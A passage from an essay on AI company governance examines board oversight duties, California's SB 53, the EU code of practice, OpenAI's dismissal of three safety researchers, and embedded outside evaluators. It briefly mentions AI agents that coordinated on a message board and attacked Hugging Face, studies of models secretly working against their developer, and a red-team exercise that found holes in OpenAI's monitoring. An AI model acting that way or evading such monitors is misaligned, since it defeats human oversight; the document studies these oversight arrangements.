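The rule comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a health care company that had paid about $250 million over allegations that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for reporting problems to them. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the rule in 2006 and said directors break it if they make no attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it. They aren't liable for running a poor system honestly. The Caremark judge called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win with.

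For more than two decades courts dismissed most of these claims early. Then, in 2019, the Supreme Court let one continue in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A stockholder used his right to inspect the company's records, and he built his case largely on what they lacked:

- The board had no committee responsible for food safety.
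- Managers had no regular duty to tell the board about food safety problems.
- The board had no schedule for discussing the subject.
- The minutes contained no sign that directors heard about the alarming reports managers had received before the deaths.

Blue Bell argued that it followed food safety regulations and that government inspectors visited its plants. The court said this didn't show that the directors had any system of their own for monitoring safety, which was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The case had not reached trial, so the court took the stockholder's allegations as true. It allowed his suit to proceed without deciding whether the directors were liable.

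The ruling gives directors a reason to hold regular safety discussions and record them. Delaware strengthened that reason in March 2025, when it limited most stockholder inspections to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. If a board discusses a danger only by telephone, its members may later find it harder to prove they discussed it.

The rule secures a minimum version of the second condition, and only for the board. OpenAI's former directors said their board learned of safety problems by accident or when the chief executive chose to mention them. A board in that position today would have good reason to worry about *Marchand*. But directors can probably satisfy the first part of the rule by creating a committee with a name, a schedule and minutes, all of which Credit Suisse's committee had.

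Courts have also been reluctant to use the rule against directors who let a company take a business risk that turns out badly. The rule applies most clearly when the company breaks the law. Training a dangerous model has mostly been legal, so a board that neglected the danger could argue that it had only made a poor business decision. That argument is weaker where a legislature turns a company's safety promises into legal obligations.

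### What California and the European Union require

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how their internal governance ensures that they carry out their safety processes, and how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

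The law doesn't require a safety committee, a quorum or independent members. Each company decides what its framework says about these, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by writing a vaguer framework. But the law does make it harder to drop a review quietly, because a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

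SB 53 is more specific about how staff can report dangers. A large developer must let certain employees report anonymously, tell them each month what it is doing about their report, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to show that person the report. In 2024, members of Congress asked Sam Altman how many reports from OpenAI's hotline reached the board. All reports that fall under the law should now reach it.

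Quarterly reports can still come too late. If someone at OpenAI had used such a channel on 26 May 2026 to report the agents' message board, the company could have waited until late August to tell its directors, about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The law sets only the longest delay allowed, so a company can choose to alert its review bodies within a day.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring internal audit. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for these models began to apply in August 2025. Under Commitment 8, a signatory must make someone responsible for assessing whether its processes for managing severe risks are adequate, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. Gomez and colleagues note that the code lets companies choose who does this and how. The commitment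 also requires companies to give the people responsible adequate resources, including staff, money and computing power. It is the only rule discussed here that directly addresses the third condition, having the staff and skill to judge.

A company could satisfy Commitment 8 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI without telling its main review body anything. OpenAI, for example, has made the board of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing serious risks under EU rules, so an assessment of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) might go to that board and never reach the Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

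### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A staff channel works only if people expect to keep their jobs after using it. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, without specifying what he had said or when. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, and he believed it dismissed him because of those warnings. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation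 that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's directors, the SSC, SAG and the Mission Advisory Council, another advisory body. They worried their dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak openly about safety, and asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside monitors. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they wrote that Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

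OpenAI replied the next day. Its research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, forgave good-faith mistakes, and was completing contracts with outside assessors. OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled, and said it generally kept employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed the statement.

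Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. Someone can mishandle secrets and also be an irritating critic, and managers may punish a critic for breaking a rule that they let others break. Comparing these cases with how OpenAI treated other employees who had shared similar material would be one way to find out. The SSC can demand information from the company, so it could ask for the investigation's files and for those comparisons, but there is no public sign of whether it has.

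OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, despite Korbak's fear that it would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back. The agreement was narrower than METR had proposed.

The effect on other staff doesn't depend much on who is right. Employees who read both accounts know that three colleagues who dealt with outside safety groups lost their jobs, but not which act led to this. In the earlier example of four handovers, a tester's warning had a 41 per cent chance of reaching the committee. If fear lowers her chance of speaking up from 80 to 50 per cent, the warning's chance falls to 26 per cent (0.5 × 0.8³).

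SB 53 may not protect this kind of contact. It bars a developer from punishing certain safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate, but the list does not include outside evaluators. If an employee shows that a protected report to someone on that list contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

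A company could remove much of this uncertainty by writing down what staff may tell a named evaluator and promising that the board committee will review any dismissal of someone who had recently reported a danger. The committee would then learn of such cases without relying on an open letter.

### The September promises

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with access inside a company over a period of time. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having such evaluators. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

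Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what they thought such access should involve. The minimum conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) include:

- Evaluators keep full editorial control, and have no other significant business with the company.
- They get the access of senior employees who do similar work, including private conversations with staff.
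- The company may remove information only to protect a few interests, such as security and privacy, and only for a limited time.
- Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including secure funding.
- They can communicate promptly and without filtering with the company's board and other oversight bodies.

The last of these is the most useful to a review body. Directors can read secret findings, so they don't have to wait for a report to be redacted. They would also get information that doesn't pass through the managers they supervise.

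The White House Accord followed on 29 September. Its six signatories promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and the Associated Press reported that the accord also covers a board committee. A board committee with its own outside auditor would be much better able to notice a bypass, but nobody can sue a company for ignoring the accord.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

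Anthropic gave METR's team access in October. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a research laboratory that evaluates AI models; and Goodfire, a company that analyses how models work internally. Apollo has described the terms of its agreement in the most detail.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
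|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's models, safety practices and risk management | A separate task for each assessor, mostly about how models behave in training and internal use |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | Selected models, code, data and monitoring records, depending on the task |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved |
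| Kept back | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | From Apollo, anything OpenAI withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence |
| Duration | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo; METR's first assessment covers one training run |

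#### Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, received Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. These terms seem to have improved during the negotiations. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic later became more open.

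Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for its evaluators, and only METR is at the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is at the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it might give SecureBio more access later.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its approach to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which can't choose or dismiss its inspectors, Anthropic chose METR. METR's access depends on an agreement between the two, so it has some reason to keep the relationship friendly.

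METR's earlier work for Anthropic shows how much redaction can remove. On 5 November it published a review concluding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR wrote that some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk were redacted. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster and worsen the risks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also said that the review was separate from the embedded evaluators, so it doesn't show how the new terms will work. His argument against publication would not justify keeping the full report from Anthropic's board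 committee or from the trustees who choose some of its directors.

#### OpenAI's arrangements

OpenAI described the access as deep. It includes some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, according to a company post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

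Goodfire's work is harder to count as outside oversight, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought it looked like contract work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. Declining suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it is unusual for a client to have tried to buy its evaluator.

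The restrictions on talking to staff matter most for finding out how warnings get passed on. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours, and the approved list at least tells the people on it that they may speak. But if an engineer told Apollo that SAG never saw a worrying test result, OpenAI would learn that somebody had raised the matter, and quite possibly who, before the public heard about it.

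Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. She thought only two of them could really talk to employees. Messages might show whom the internal team told in May about the agents' message board. Assessors who see only models and monitoring records can learn what the agents did, but not which managers knew. Anthropic's terms may give outside assessors more access. If its risk assessment teams use the company's messaging system, METR's team should have roughly the same access, though this isn't explicit in the published accounts.

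Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work would be less extensive than METR had proposed. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but most of its points come from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

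OpenAI replied to critics that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and can get company statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would have the tools and models that mattered most for judging the main safety claims. That may be right for claims about models, but it is less convincing for claims about oversight, where the evidence is mostly in conversations and messages.

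OpenAI said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, which is plausible because the accord calls for independent assessment without defining it closely. The agreements fall well short of the employee-like access that Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz concluded the same, though he welcomed the work and the choice of assessors. Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, had signed the evaluators' letter in a personal capacity. Two months later his organisation agreed to use models, documents and researchers that OpenAI had approved in advance. He may reasonably have decided that limited access was better than none, but his organisation's agreement suggests that evaluators can't get the letter's conditions just by asking.

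### Can evaluators examine the review bodies?

Embedded evaluators help most with the third condition, the skill to judge. Directors who spend a few days a month on oversight can't check a training run themselves, but METR or Apollo can. Outsiders can also find faults that insiders miss. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March.

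Evaluators also have limits. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones. It had so much material that it had AI agents do much of the analysis, though it considered them far less reliable than human researchers. A review body that relies on such a report should ask which parts a person checked.

External reviewers' reports can also arrive after the decisions they concern. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, and its review of a section of the February report in May. Evaluators inside the company may tell managers and directors what they find much sooner, which is a good reason to put them there.

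No evaluator is publicly known to be assigned to examine a review body itself. Transluce comes closest. It plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). The study could show whether SAG and the SSC receive bad results and whether those results change anything. METR may publish findings about Anthropic's practices, and could presumably ask how the company's Responsible Scaling Officer and its board's safety committee use the evidence they get.

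Either study would need much less secret material than an assessment of a model. For a sample of releases, the evaluator would need the first test results, the papers each body received, the minutes, and the date the first users got the model. A company that let METR or Transluce publish even a short account of that comparison would be the first to give outsiders direct evidence about whether its review bodies work.
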